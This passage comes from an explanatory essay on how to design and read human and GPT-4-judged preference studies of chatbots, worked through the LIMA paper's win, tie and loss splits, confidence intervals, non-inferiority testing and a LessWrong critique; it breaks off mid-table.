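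The difficulty of the prompts also matters. LMSYS argued that good chatbots answered the prompts in Alpaca's test so well that people had trouble telling them apart. If so, Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 may partly reflect easy prompts. LMSYS instead had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of eight categories, including role play, coding and rough numerical estimates. These questions are harder, but nobody knows how closely they resemble what users ask.

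The choice of prompts can even change which model comes out ahead. *QLoRA* reports its comparisons as Elo ratings, a system from chess that has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Each model starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points after every comparison, with larger changes for unexpected results. The order of the comparisons affects the ratings, so *QLoRA* repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random seeds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest Guanaco model led ChatGPT by 1,022 to 966 on the 80 Vicuna questions, an expected win rate of 58%. On 953 prompts from OASST1, it trailed by 1,008 to 1,015, an expected win rate of 49%, even though its training data came from the same collection and might have given it an advantage.

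### Generating the responses

Zhou and colleagues generated one response per prompt from each model. They used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which draws each token from only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, and a temperature of 0.7. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens, whereas the temperature of 3 evened out the Stack Exchange communities. At 0.7, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely. A repetition penalty of 1.2 made tokens that had already appeared less likely, and responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

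The paper gives these settings for all the baselines. Commercial chat products may not have let researchers control every setting, and the paper doesn't discuss this. If LIMA ran with settings its developers knew well while Bard ran with Google's defaults, the results would reflect differences in settings as well as differences between the models.

One response per prompt is a sensible use of a limited budget. Luck affects each pair, but much of it cancels out over 300 prompts, and a new prompt usually adds more information than a second response to an old one. However, the test can't measure how consistently a model handles the same prompt. A model that always fails on the same fifth of prompts would get about the same result as one that fails on every prompt a fifth of the time.

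The opponent also needs a fair chance to perform well. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). The rate fell to 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt began with a few examples of instructions and good answers, a change that required no training. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best opening text. LIMA's opponents were already assistants, so they needed such help less than GPT-3 did.

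### Choosing the raters

LIMA's raters were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Zhou and colleagues give no details about recruitment, screening or pay.

OpenAI put much more effort into its raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. They chose people partly for their ability to identify sensitive prompts and their agreement with the researchers. They also trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. This selection and training should make judgments more careful, but it also brings them closer to OpenAI's own idea of a good answer. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

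The raters had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group of raters from the same vendors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. LIMA partly avoids this problem because crowd workers did not write its training examples.

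Authors who rate their own model know the task well but have an interest in the result. The five students who compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 worked blind, without knowing which model had written which response. An author might still recognise a model by its habits, though that was harder here because Alpaca had learned text-davinci-003's style, including its fairly short answers. Alpaca won 50.3% of the 179 comparisons that had a winner. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 58%, and "very similar performance" is a reasonable but loose description.

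Evidence from speech models suggests that how raters are recruited may not change a ranking much. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared volunteers recruited through a public link with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The two groups' rankings were correlated and agreed best on the strongest and weakest systems. The choice of raters is most likely to matter for models close together in the middle of the ranking.

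Raters usually judge requests that somebody else wrote. Ouyang and colleagues note that a labeler can misread what the user wanted. They told labelers to skip very unclear prompts and, generally, prompts requiring expertise the labelers lacked. LIMA's form had no skip option, so a worker who couldn't follow a mathematical answer had to choose "neither" or judge by something easier to see, such as how clear the answer looked.

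### Wording the question

Zhou and colleagues told raters to exercise empathy and imagine that they had written the prompt themselves. They also asked raters to suppose they had "a super-intelligent AI assistant" and needed help with the question. Raters then chose one of three options: answer A is significantly better, answer B is significantly better, or neither is significantly better. The reference to super-intelligence may have led raters to expect a thorough, authoritative answer. Zhou and colleagues don't report trying a plainer wording.

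The word "significantly" probably matters more. A rater with a slight preference for one answer should choose "neither" on this form, but might name a winner on a form that asks which answer is better. The wording of the tie option therefore affects LIMA's headline rates, which count ties in its favour.

Removing the tie option would force raters with no preference to guess. But people often do have a preference between answers of similar quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had annotators compare pairs of responses that already had helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Even when both responses had the same score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A compromise is to offer "slightly better" and "much better" for each response, which lets readers of the study decide how to count the slight preferences.

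An overall question also leaves each rater to decide what "better" means, and one may value accuracy while another values a friendly tone. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, although labelers had put helpfulness first when producing the training data. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response made up information or ignored a constraint in the prompt. They had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

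Research on dialogue systems has long asked raters several different questions. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) asked whom they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, which speaker sounded more human, and which was more interesting. The preferred speaker can differ from one question to the next. In *HAL* (2026), a study of how to make models more humanlike, participants chatted with two randomly chosen models side by side and decided which felt more human. In 326 valid comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did worse than Qwen2.5-14B, an open model without the study's special training. This result is not evidence that Qwen is the more useful assistant. The researchers also asked participants afterwards which criteria they had used, an easy addition that would have improved LIMA's study.

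### Scores instead of choices

Vicuna's evaluation used GPT-4 instead of human raters, but it shows a problem that human scores can also have. GPT-4 scored Vicuna's and ChatGPT's responses to 80 questions, giving each response a score out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. ChatGPT received 693 points in total and Vicuna 638, or 92% as many. LMSYS treated this ratio as a measure of quality and announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a note.

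The 92% figure makes Vicuna seem closer to ChatGPT than it is. By the same method, Alpaca's 583 points are 83% of the 704 that Vicuna received when GPT-4 compared those two, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also fell from 704 against Alpaca to 655.5 against Bard and 638 against ChatGPT, so GPT-4 appears to have scored it lower when the other response was stronger.

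*QLoRA* had the same difficulty when it scored Guanaco as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. Many models had overlapping confidence intervals, and the paper suggests that an 8 out of 10 has no clear meaning across different kinds of prompt, so it recommends direct comparisons. Scores work better when each refers to one narrow quality. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) has crowd workers and language models rate responses from 1 to 5 on separate criteria, such as conciseness. Unlike a head-to-head verdict, which gives only the winner, these ratings can show where a response falls short.

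### Blinding, left-right order and repeated ratings

LIMA's form labelled the responses "Answer A" and "Answer B", so the labels did not identify the models. A response may still reveal its source, such as by naming the company that made the model. Researchers can remove such sentences or check afterwards whether raters could guess the models.

Raters may also favour one side of the screen. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response more often than the first, with a difference of 5.1%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that people may be more impressed by what they read last, or that stronger models may have happened to supply more of the second responses. Nobody can separate these explanations afterwards, which is a good reason to assign sides at random from the start.

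Another check is to show some pairs again with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of evaluation in many languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. People also change their minds, so not every reversal is due to position. Position bias shows up as a tendency to choose one side, and *PARIKSHA* found no particular tendency to do so. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes measuring this bias for each person by showing them 15 pairs, showing the same pairs reversed, and calculating the share of biased choices.

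These results suggest that position has a small effect on human raters. If position caused the entire 5.1% difference and LIMA always appeared second, its win rate would be roughly 2.5 points higher than with random placement, too little to explain how well it did against DaVinci003. Randomising position is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

Researchers must also decide how many people judge each pair. *QLoRA* used three for its head-to-head comparisons and two for its scores against ChatGPT. In the InstructGPT study, only one contractor labelled most comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels would have helped identify where contractors disagree. If three people each independently have a 75% chance of picking the answer most people would choose, their majority vote will pick it 84% of the time. But the same money could pay for single ratings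 on three times as many prompts, which usually gives a more precise average. A good compromise is to collect one rating for most pairs and several for a random sample.

LIMA's paper leaves out several facts that a reader would need to judge the study fully:

- The number of crowd workers. If a few people did most of the work, the result may reflect their tastes.
- The number of ratings for each pair, and how the researchers combined ratings that disagreed.
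- Whether they randomised the order of the two responses.
- The average length of each model's responses, without which nobody can estimate how far length influenced the raters.
- Confidence intervals for the human preference rates, although the paper gives them for its ablations.

Someone repeating the study would have to guess the missing details, so a different result could come from the model or from those guesses. The omissions don't show that the researchers did anything wrong, and they may well have randomised the order.

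### How much the raters agreed

If two people often disagree about the same pair of responses, one person's verdict is weak evidence of which response is better. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 randomly chosen prompts, each with two responses. Two raters scored one point when they gave the same answer, half a point when only one of them called a tie, and nothing when they chose opposite winners. Agreement averaged 82% between two crowd workers, 81% between a crowd worker and an author, and 78% between two authors. Zhou and colleagues call this decent agreement.

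To interpret 82%, one needs to know what raters would score without reading anything. Two people who choose at random among three options have nine equally likely combinations of answers. In three they match, in four exactly one person calls a tie, and in two they choose opposite winners. The expected score is

(3 × 1 + 4 × ½ + 2 × 0) / 9 = 5/9 ≈ 56%

A standard correction measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

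corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For crowd workers this is (0.82 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 78% agreement between two authors becomes about 0.5. Raters agreed well above chance, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

The correction assumes that raters who guess use all three options equally often. If they instead call a tie with probability t and split the rest evenly between the two models, chance agreement is ½ + t²/2. If they call ties 20% of the time, chance agreement is 52% and the corrected value rises to about 0.63. If they call ties half the time, chance agreement is 62.5% and the corrected value falls to 0.52. The paper doesn't report how often raters called a tie on these 50 items, so the corrected value could be somewhat higher or lower than 0.59.

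Because half points are given when only one rater calls a tie, different patterns of agreement can produce the same score. A score of 82% could mean that raters gave identical answers on 82% of items and opposite ones on 18%, or that they gave identical answers on 64% and one rater called a tie on the other 36%. The second case would be less worrying because the raters would never have picked opposite winners. The sample is also small. If each item received one agreement score, the 95% margin of error would be between 7 and 11 points, so the gap between 82% and 78% may be due to chance.

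Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare for the same reasons. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time and the second group 77.3%. That looks lower than LIMA's 82%, but LIMA gives half points for some ties, and Ouyang and colleagues don't describe doing so. For Guanaco, *QLoRA* reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.42 among human raters. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, based on how often raters chose each option, and the standard version gives no half points.

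Agreement also depends on which models the raters compare. In the Guanaco study, raters agreed less when both systems were strong, and the researchers themselves disagreed on many pairs of responses from ChatGPT and the largest Guanaco model. The 50 items used to measure agreement in LIMA were chosen at random, so they probably mixed easy pairs with close ones. People may have agreed less about LIMA and Bard than the 82% agreement rate suggests.

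High agreement among raters doesn't make their verdict correct, because they may all favor long answers or all miss the same factual error.

### GPT-4 as a second annotator

Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with GPT-4 as the annotator, giving it the same instructions and data as the crowd workers. On the 50 shared items, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time and with authors 79%, about as often as two authors agreed with each other. It almost always agreed with itself. They concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human annotators, and found largely the same trends in its preferences as in the human ones. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's responses to its own 19% of the time.

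GPT-4's agreement with the crowd workers supports the human results because it suggests they don't come from one careless group. But the support is limited if GPT-4 and the workers favor the same kinds of answer. A judge's consistency with its own earlier verdicts adds little, since a biased judge can repeat the same biased verdict every time.

Response order affects GPT-4 more than it seems to affect people. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 tends to favour the first response, especially when the two are close in quality. In the Guanaco study, Alpaca 65B received 63% of ChatGPT's score when ChatGPT's response came first and 78% when Alpaca's did. To address this, the AlpaGasus team showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

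GPT-4 was both a judge and a competitor in the Guanaco study. On the 80 Vicuna questions, its responses earned an Elo rating of 1,348 when it was the judge and 1,176 when humans were. It may have favoured its own style, or noticed strengths that crowd workers missed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists a preference for their own output among the biases of language-model judges, along with biases related to the position and length of responses.

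LLM judges may also use ties differently from people. In *PARIKSHA*, when human annotators found made-up content in both responses, they still picked a winner in 53% of cases, while the LLM judge picked one in 87%. A rate that adds ties to wins could therefore change with the judge even if the balance between wins and losses stays the same.

*QLoRA*, which introduced the Guanaco models, found much weaker agreement between GPT-4 and human raters than *LIMA* did. The kappa between GPT-4 and the majority vote of human raters was 0.25. Human ratings imply that the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion parameters, would beat ChatGPT 63% of the time, while GPT-4's ratings imply 38%. The two studies used different prompts, models and agreement measures, so their results may not conflict. But *QLoRA* used only 80 questions and *LIMA*'s agreement figures come from only 50 items, too few in either case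 to establish that GPT-4 can replace human raters.

Agreement percentages need the same care with newer judges. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), experts labelled 1,920 responses as better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer, using the same criteria as an LLM judge. The raw agreement between the experts and the LLM judge was 84.8% on proactivity and 98.4% on safety. Two judges who each gave the same label to a random 98% of responses would agree about 96% of the time by chance.

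### A checklist for a sound study

- Ask people who had no part in building the training data to write or select the test prompts. Add a second set that suits the opponent.
- Record each model's version, settings and dates, give the opponent a sensible prompt, and publish all the responses.
- Describe the raters and let them skip prompts they don't understand. Start each of them with an easy pair, as *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) did by setting a conversation with a weak chatbot beside one between two people. A rater who gets that wrong may not be paying attention.
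- Ask a plain question, allow ties, and separate slight preferences from strong ones. Ask for reasons on a sample of pairs.
- Hide the models' names, randomise the sides, and repeat about a tenth of the pairs with the sides swapped.
- Collect several ratings on a random sample of pairs, and report agreement together with the level expected by chance.
- If an LLM also judges, show it both orders and publish its verdicts separately.
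- Report wins, ties and losses, and test whether the wins could be luck. *ACUTE-EVAL* suggests a binomial test, which treats each verdict as a coin toss. Even 60 wins in 100 comparisons without ties are less conclusive than they look, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

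## Reading an "equivalent or preferred" rate

Each of LIMA's five comparisons produced three numbers, and the paper's abstract combines them into one. Let W be the share of prompts on which raters preferred LIMA's response, L the share on which they preferred the opponent's, and T the share on which they called neither significantly better. Every prompt falls into one of these groups, so W + T + L = 1, and

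equivalent-or-preferred rate = W + T = 1 − L

The rate depends only on the losses. "Equivalent or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases" and "worse than GPT-4's in 57% of cases" are the same result. A reader who sees only the 43% figure can't tell whether LIMA beat GPT-4 on 40% of the prompts or on none.

### Why 50% is the wrong line

People naturally compare the result of a two-sided contest with 50%, which is correct when raters have to pick a winner. When raters can call a tie, two equally good models still win equally often, so each wins (1 − T)/2 of the comparisons. Adding the ties gives each model a rate of

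(1 − T)/2 + T = (1 + T)/2

An "equivalent or preferred" rate counts every tie in favour of both models, so their two rates add up to 1 + T, where T is the fraction of prompts on which raters call a tie. Two equal models therefore each score 60% if raters call a tie on 20% of prompts, and 70% if they call a tie on 40%.

Subtracting the equal-models score from the actual rate gives

(W + T) − (1 + T)/2 = (W − L)/2

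which is half the net preference, the share of wins minus the share of losses. Two models with the same rate can therefore be in quite different positions if raters called ties more often for one than for the other.

### LIMA against Claude

Raters preferred LIMA's response to Claude's on 24% of prompts, called a tie on 22% and preferred Claude's on 54%. On 300 prompts, that is 72 wins, 66 ties and 162 losses. LIMA's equivalent-or-preferred rate is 24% + 22% = 46%.

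In the same verdicts, people found Claude's answers equivalent or preferable to LIMA's in 76% of cases (54% preferred Claude and 22% were ties). With the same share of ties, two equal models would each have scored 61%. LIMA scored 15 points below that level and Claude 15 points above it.

There are several other ways to report the same 300 verdicts:

- Dropping the ties gives LIMA 24 / (24 + 54) = 31%.
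- Counting each tie as half a win, as chess does, gives LIMA 24% + 11% = 35%.
- The net preference is 24 − 54 = −30 points.

Each of these figures makes it obvious which model won. The correct reference point is again 50% for the first two, and it is zero for net preference. The drawback of dropping ties is that 24 wins and 54 losses give the same 31% whether the study also had 22 ties or 2,000. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops them deliberately to get a best case, and finds that other ways of counting ties make the gap between two models look smaller. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same information as net preference, since the result is always (1 + net preference)/2. Net preference is perhaps easier to picture, since here it means that Claude gave the preferred answer on 30 more prompts out of 100 than LIMA did.

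### All five opponents and both kinds of rater

Zhou and colleagues published the full splits for both the crowd workers and GPT-4 as raters in the body of the paper. The last three columns follow from those splits.

| Opponent | Rater | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | Equivalent or preferred | Equal models would score | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 62.5% | −39 |
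| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 19% | 15% | 66% | 34% | 57.5% | −47 |
| Claude | People | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 61% | −30 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | 14% | 23% | 63% | 37% | 61.5% | −49 |
| Bard | People | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 62.5% | −9 |
| Bard | GPT-4 | 27% | 26% | 47% | 53% | 63% | −20 |
| DaVinci003 | People | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 60.5% | +9 |
| DaVinci003 | GPT-4 | 54% | 23% | 23% | 77% | 61.5% | +31 |
| Alpaca 65B | People | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 60.5% | +27 |
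| Alpaca 65B | GPT-4 | 64% | 19% | 17% | 83% | 59.5% | +47 |

The 58% against Bard is the figure most likely to mislead, because people preferred Bard's response more often than LIMA's. LIMA lost 42% of the comparisons, so any tie share above 16% would put its wins below its losses. Ties made up 25%, which leaves 33% for wins.

LIMA's 65% against DaVinci003 does reflect a lead, because it won on 44% of prompts and lost on 35%, with ties on the other 21%. The same 65% would not have reflected a lead if raters had called ties on 30% or more of prompts. With ties on 35%, for example, LIMA would have won on 30% and lost on 35%.

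A model with rate R has more wins than losses only if the share of ties, T, is below 2R − 1. When R is under 50%, that limit is negative, so the model must have lost more often than it won. From the abstract alone, a reader can therefore work out that LIMA lost to GPT-4, but not whether it beat Bard or DaVinci003.

This rule is still useful because newer studies often report the same statistic. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare the work of AI models with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals judged 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be better than or as good as the expert's. Equal performance would have produced a rate of 50% without ties and a higher rate with them, so Claude Opus 4.1 lost to the experts more often than it beat them.

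GPT-4 and the human raters favored the same side in every LIMA comparison, but GPT-4's margins were wider. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 was 9 points with human raters and 31 with GPT-4, and its deficit against Bard was 9 points with human raters and 20 with GPT-4. Ties can also change the "equivalent or preferred" rate when wins barely change. Against GPT-4's own responses, LIMA won 18% of comparisons with human raters and 19% with GPT-4, yet its rate fell from 43% to 34% because GPT-4 called fewer ties and more losses. The rate and the net preference can also rank opponents differently. In GPT-4's verdicts, LIMA had a higher rate against Claude than against GPT-4 (37% to 34%) but a slightly worse net preference (−49 to −47).

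### How much could be luck

A different set of 300 prompts would have given somewhat different numbers. For a simple share such as the 43%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57/300) ≈ 5.6 points

The true rate against GPT-4 could thus plausibly be between about 37% and 49%, all far below the 62.5% that an equal model would have scored.

Net preference needs a different formula. Score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is W − L. The average of the squared scores is W + L, since wins and losses both square to 1. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, so for n prompts

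variance of net preference = (W + L − (W − L)²)/n

Against Bard, the variance of the net preference is (0.75 − 0.0081)/300, or about 0.00247. Multiplying its square root, about 0.05, by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.7 points. The interval around the net preference of −9 therefore runs from −18.7 to +0.7, which just includes zero. The published percentages are rounded, but the interval still barely includes zero with the least favourable counts that fit them, 98 wins and 127 losses. Against DaVinci003, the interval around +9 runs from −1.0 to +19.0 and also includes zero.

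A binomial test on the wins and losses leads to the same conclusion. If LIMA and Bard were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 99 to 126 would happen about 8% of the time. For LIMA's 132 wins and 105 losses against DaVinci003, the figure is about 9%.

Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA outperforms DaVinci003. The human verdicts favor LIMA in that comparison but don't establish that it is better, nor do they establish that Bard outperforms LIMA. GPT-4's verdicts are clearer, with intervals of +22 to +40 for DaVinci003 and −29 to −11 for Bard, but they are a more precise measure of GPT-4's preferences, not of people's. The human data do establish that raters preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B and preferred both Claude and GPT-4 to LIMA.

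The study was too small to settle the close cases. Lee gives a rule of thumb for how many verdicts with a winner a study needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is the distance from 50% after dropping ties. LIMA won 44% of its decided comparisons with Bard, so δ is 0.06 and n, the number of decided comparisons needed to detect that difference reliably, is about 730. With a quarter of comparisons tied, that takes roughly 975 prompts. LIMA's study had 225 decided comparisons with Bard, enough to reliably detect a split of about 61 to 39 but not one of 56 to 44.

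Many other human evaluations have this problem. Lee examined data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes, six had a δ of 0.10 or less, and a typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes. Lee concludes that a lack of data is often the reason a study finds no clear winner, and that one shouldn't treat such a result as evidence that the models are equal.

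### What the margin of error leaves out

These intervals treat LIMA's 300 verdicts as independent draws from one large population of prompts and raters. That is optimistic in several ways.

Each system gave one response per prompt, and all five comparisons presumably used the same LIMA responses. If those responses happened to be better than LIMA's usual output, they would have raised all five results, so a good result against one opponent doesn't independently confirm a good result against another.

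Grading more responses to the same tasks narrows the margin of error less than grading responses to new tasks would. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If all of these were independent, the margin on 47.6% would be about 2.2 points. If the nine verdicts on a task always agreed, it would be about 6.6 points, the same as for 220 independent comparisons. The actual margin is somewhere between, because nine verdicts on one accounting task reveal little about tasks in other fields.

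Shared raters can matter even more. Verdicts from the same person tend to resemble each other, since someone who likes long answers likes them on every prompt. Lee uses a standard formula for correlated judgments, in which the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ if each group has m verdicts with a correlation of ρ between them. Suppose ten crowd workers had each judged 30 of the pairs with Bard, with a correlation of 0.05. The variance would be 2.45 times as large, and the margin would grow from 9.7 points to about 15. Nobody can make this correction for the actual study without knowing the number of workers.

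The interval estimates what would happen with another 300 prompts from the same authors, their friends and the same Reddit forum. People using a real product might ask for more code, more translation or more follow-up questions, which could shift the result in either direction. No formula can correct for the choice of prompts, and tripling the number from the same sources would only make the estimate for those sources more precise.

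### What a tie means

The abstract's word "equivalent" is stronger than the option raters chose, "Neither is significantly better". Raters might choose that option when both responses were excellent, when both were bad, when they slightly preferred one, or when they were unsure or in a hurry.

In LIMA's results, the tie share was between 21% and 25% for all five opponents, and LIMA tied with GPT-4 as often as with Bard. This gives a reason to doubt that ties meant equality. If they did, raters should have called the most ties against Bard and DaVinci003, the two opponents most evenly matched with LIMA, and far fewer against GPT-4.

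Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found the same thing on a much larger scale, using three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, one with 106,000 votes on 55 models. Users called a draw in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. Models with similar ratings drew hardly more often than models with very different ones, but the question did make a difference. In a sample of 3,000 votes whose questions GPT-4.1 had graded, draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. This makes sense, because two assistants of very different ability can both answer an easy factual question correctly.

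Tang and colleagues also tried ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings. This improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating method. The gain is small, but if draws were evidence that two models have equal ability, ignoring them should have made predictions worse.

A test designer can raise an equivalent-or-preferred rate, even by accident, by including easy prompts on which the models tie. Suppose a third of LIMA's test prompts had been so easy that every assistant tied on them, while the other two thirds gave the same results as before. Against Claude, LIMA would then have 16% wins, 48% ties and 36% losses. Its rate would rise from 46% to 64%, although neither model had changed. Its win rate excluding ties would stay at 31%.

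Hurried raters can have the same effect. If they call a tie on a third of the pairs without reading them, LIMA's rate against Claude again becomes 64%. If they instead guess a winner at random on those pairs, the rate rises only to 47%. In both cases the net preference shrinks from −30 to −20, so careless rating makes a weaker model look closer to a stronger one. Attention checks are therefore most important in a study meant to show that two models are similar.

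The tie share also depends on the judge, as *PARIKSHA* found. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged responses to real users' questions and called a tie on only 4.25% of the single-turn questions. At that tie share, equal models would each have an "equivalent or preferred" rate of about 52%, compared with 65% to 70% at the tie shares Tang and colleagues report for human voters.

Grading each response separately would at least show whether tied answers were good. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's responses and judged 50% excellent, 38% acceptable, and 12% failures to do what the prompt asked. With only six failures, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 24%. They then added 13 prompts unlike anything in the training data, for 20 such prompts in all, and judged 45% of the responses excellent and 20% failures. These grades suggest that most of LIMA's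 ties involved a decent answer, but the other models' responses weren't graded this way, so nobody knows how many ties were between two failures.

### Testing whether a model is "no worse"

A team that wants to claim its cheap model is about as good as an expensive one can test this directly with a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the typical situation, in which a candidate model is simpler or cheaper than a reference model and the team needs to know whether any loss in performance is small enough to accept. This situation fits LIMA well, since LIMA's appeal is that it needs so little data.

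The test requires a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that researchers must fix it before they see the data, as regulators require for non-inferiority trials. The paper uses a 2-point margin for its own accuracy comparisons and advises a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. The candidate passes if the 95% interval rules out a deficit as large as the margin.

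If LIMA had set a margin of 10 points of net preference, its model would pass when the whole interval was above −10. With 20% ties, a net preference of −10 means 35% wins and 45% losses.

| Opponent | Net preference (people) | 95% interval | Result with a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −39 | −47.8 to −30.2 | Worse by more than the margin |
| Claude | −30 | −39.4 to −20.6 | Worse by more than the margin |
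| Bard | −9 | −18.7 to +0.7 | Undecided |
| DaVinci003 | +9 | −1.0 to +19.0 | Non-inferior |
| Alpaca 65B | +27 | +17.4 to +36.6 | Non-inferior, and better |

The result against DaVinci003 is more impressive than the earlier test suggested. The data can't show that LIMA is better, but they rule out that it is much worse, and this conclusion holds for any margin of 2 points or more. It would still hold if shared raters made the interval about 1.6 times as wide, as in the example of the ten crowd workers. It is notable that a model trained on a thousand examples is not much worse than an assistant trained with RLHF, although the two had different base models.

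The Bard result shows why the margin has to be chosen before the results are seen. Someone who had seen the interval could choose a margin of 20 points and declare LIMA non-inferior to Bard. The 10-point margin used here has the same weakness, because Zhou and colleagues set no margin and their results were already known when this one was chosen. The table illustrates the method but can't replace a test planned in advance.

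Non-inferiority tests also need many prompts. With 300 prompts, 25% ties and a margin of 10 points, a model exactly as good as its opponent would pass only about half the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 790 prompts, or about 3,150 if the margin were 5 points.

A margin is also useful in very large studies. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) observes that differences between models in the middle of a ranking can be statistically significant even when their scores are very close. It recommends testing whether the difference exceeds a margin based on knowledge of the field. Researchers who base the margin on the scores instead should use one part of the data to choose it and another to run the test.

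### Nardo's objection and the replies

In *MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". One of Nardo's main complaints was that the abstract lumps "equivalent" together with "strictly preferred", which makes LIMA sound better than it is. Another was that a rater who chose "neither is significantly better" had not said the responses were equivalent.

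Nardo also estimated what would have happened without a tie option. The method assumes that raters have a preference on a continuous scale, that these preferences follow a bell curve, and that raters name a winner only when their preference is strong enough. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, LIMA's share is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(W) + Φ⁻¹(1 − L))/2)

For LIMA against Claude, Φ⁻¹(0.24) is about −0.71 and Φ⁻¹(0.46) is about −0.10. Their average is −0.40, which corresponds to 34%. The same calculation gives LIMA 64% against Alpaca, 54% against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard and 29% against GPT-4. Counting each tie as half a win changes all five results by no more than two points, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the bell curve. Nardo asked whether such numbers "strongly support" the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, as the paper claims.

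One commenter thought the critique was overstated because GPT-4 was the best model available. Competing with it is much harder than competing with a model trained on the same compute, or with one without fine-tuning. This makes it impressive that people preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's on 18% of prompts, but it doesn't justify leaving the split between wins and ties out of the abstract.

Nardo had also criticised the paper for using human raters and no standard benchmarks. The same commenter replied that human evaluation is probably better than most benchmarks, because test questions can leak into training data, crowd-written questions may have wrong answers, and a benchmark built from questions that earlier models got wrong is hard to interpret. Another commenter pointed out that benchmarks such as MMLU measure abilities that alignment training is unlikely to improve, and Nardo agreed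 that these aren't tests of alignment. These replies defend the choice of human raters quite well, but again they don't address how the paper added up the verdicts.

Nardo is right about the abstract. The objection matters most for the 58% against Bard, which most readers would take for a win. It matters less for the 65% against DaVinci003, which LIMA did beat. The paper's introduction also says plainly that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard. But Nardo went too far in a later comment, saying the results suggest that fine-tuning is much worse than RLHF or Constitutional AI. Claude and GPT-4 beat LIMA, but they also had different base models, and DaVinci003 did no better than LIMA despite having RLHF.

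Adding ties to wins is reasonable for some purposes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts a task as a success if a model's work beats or ties an expert's. An employer deciding whether to use a model may only need its work to be no worse than an expert's. The rate then describes how often the model is good enough, provided the judge is trustworthy. In a small check, the main LLM judge in *Joules-to-GDP* agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. LIMA, by contrast, was compared with other chatbots, and readers of such a comparison mostly want to know which one people preferred.

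| Question | Does an equivalent-or-preferred rate answer it? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| How often did raters find the model's response worse? | Yes, subtract the rate from 100% | |
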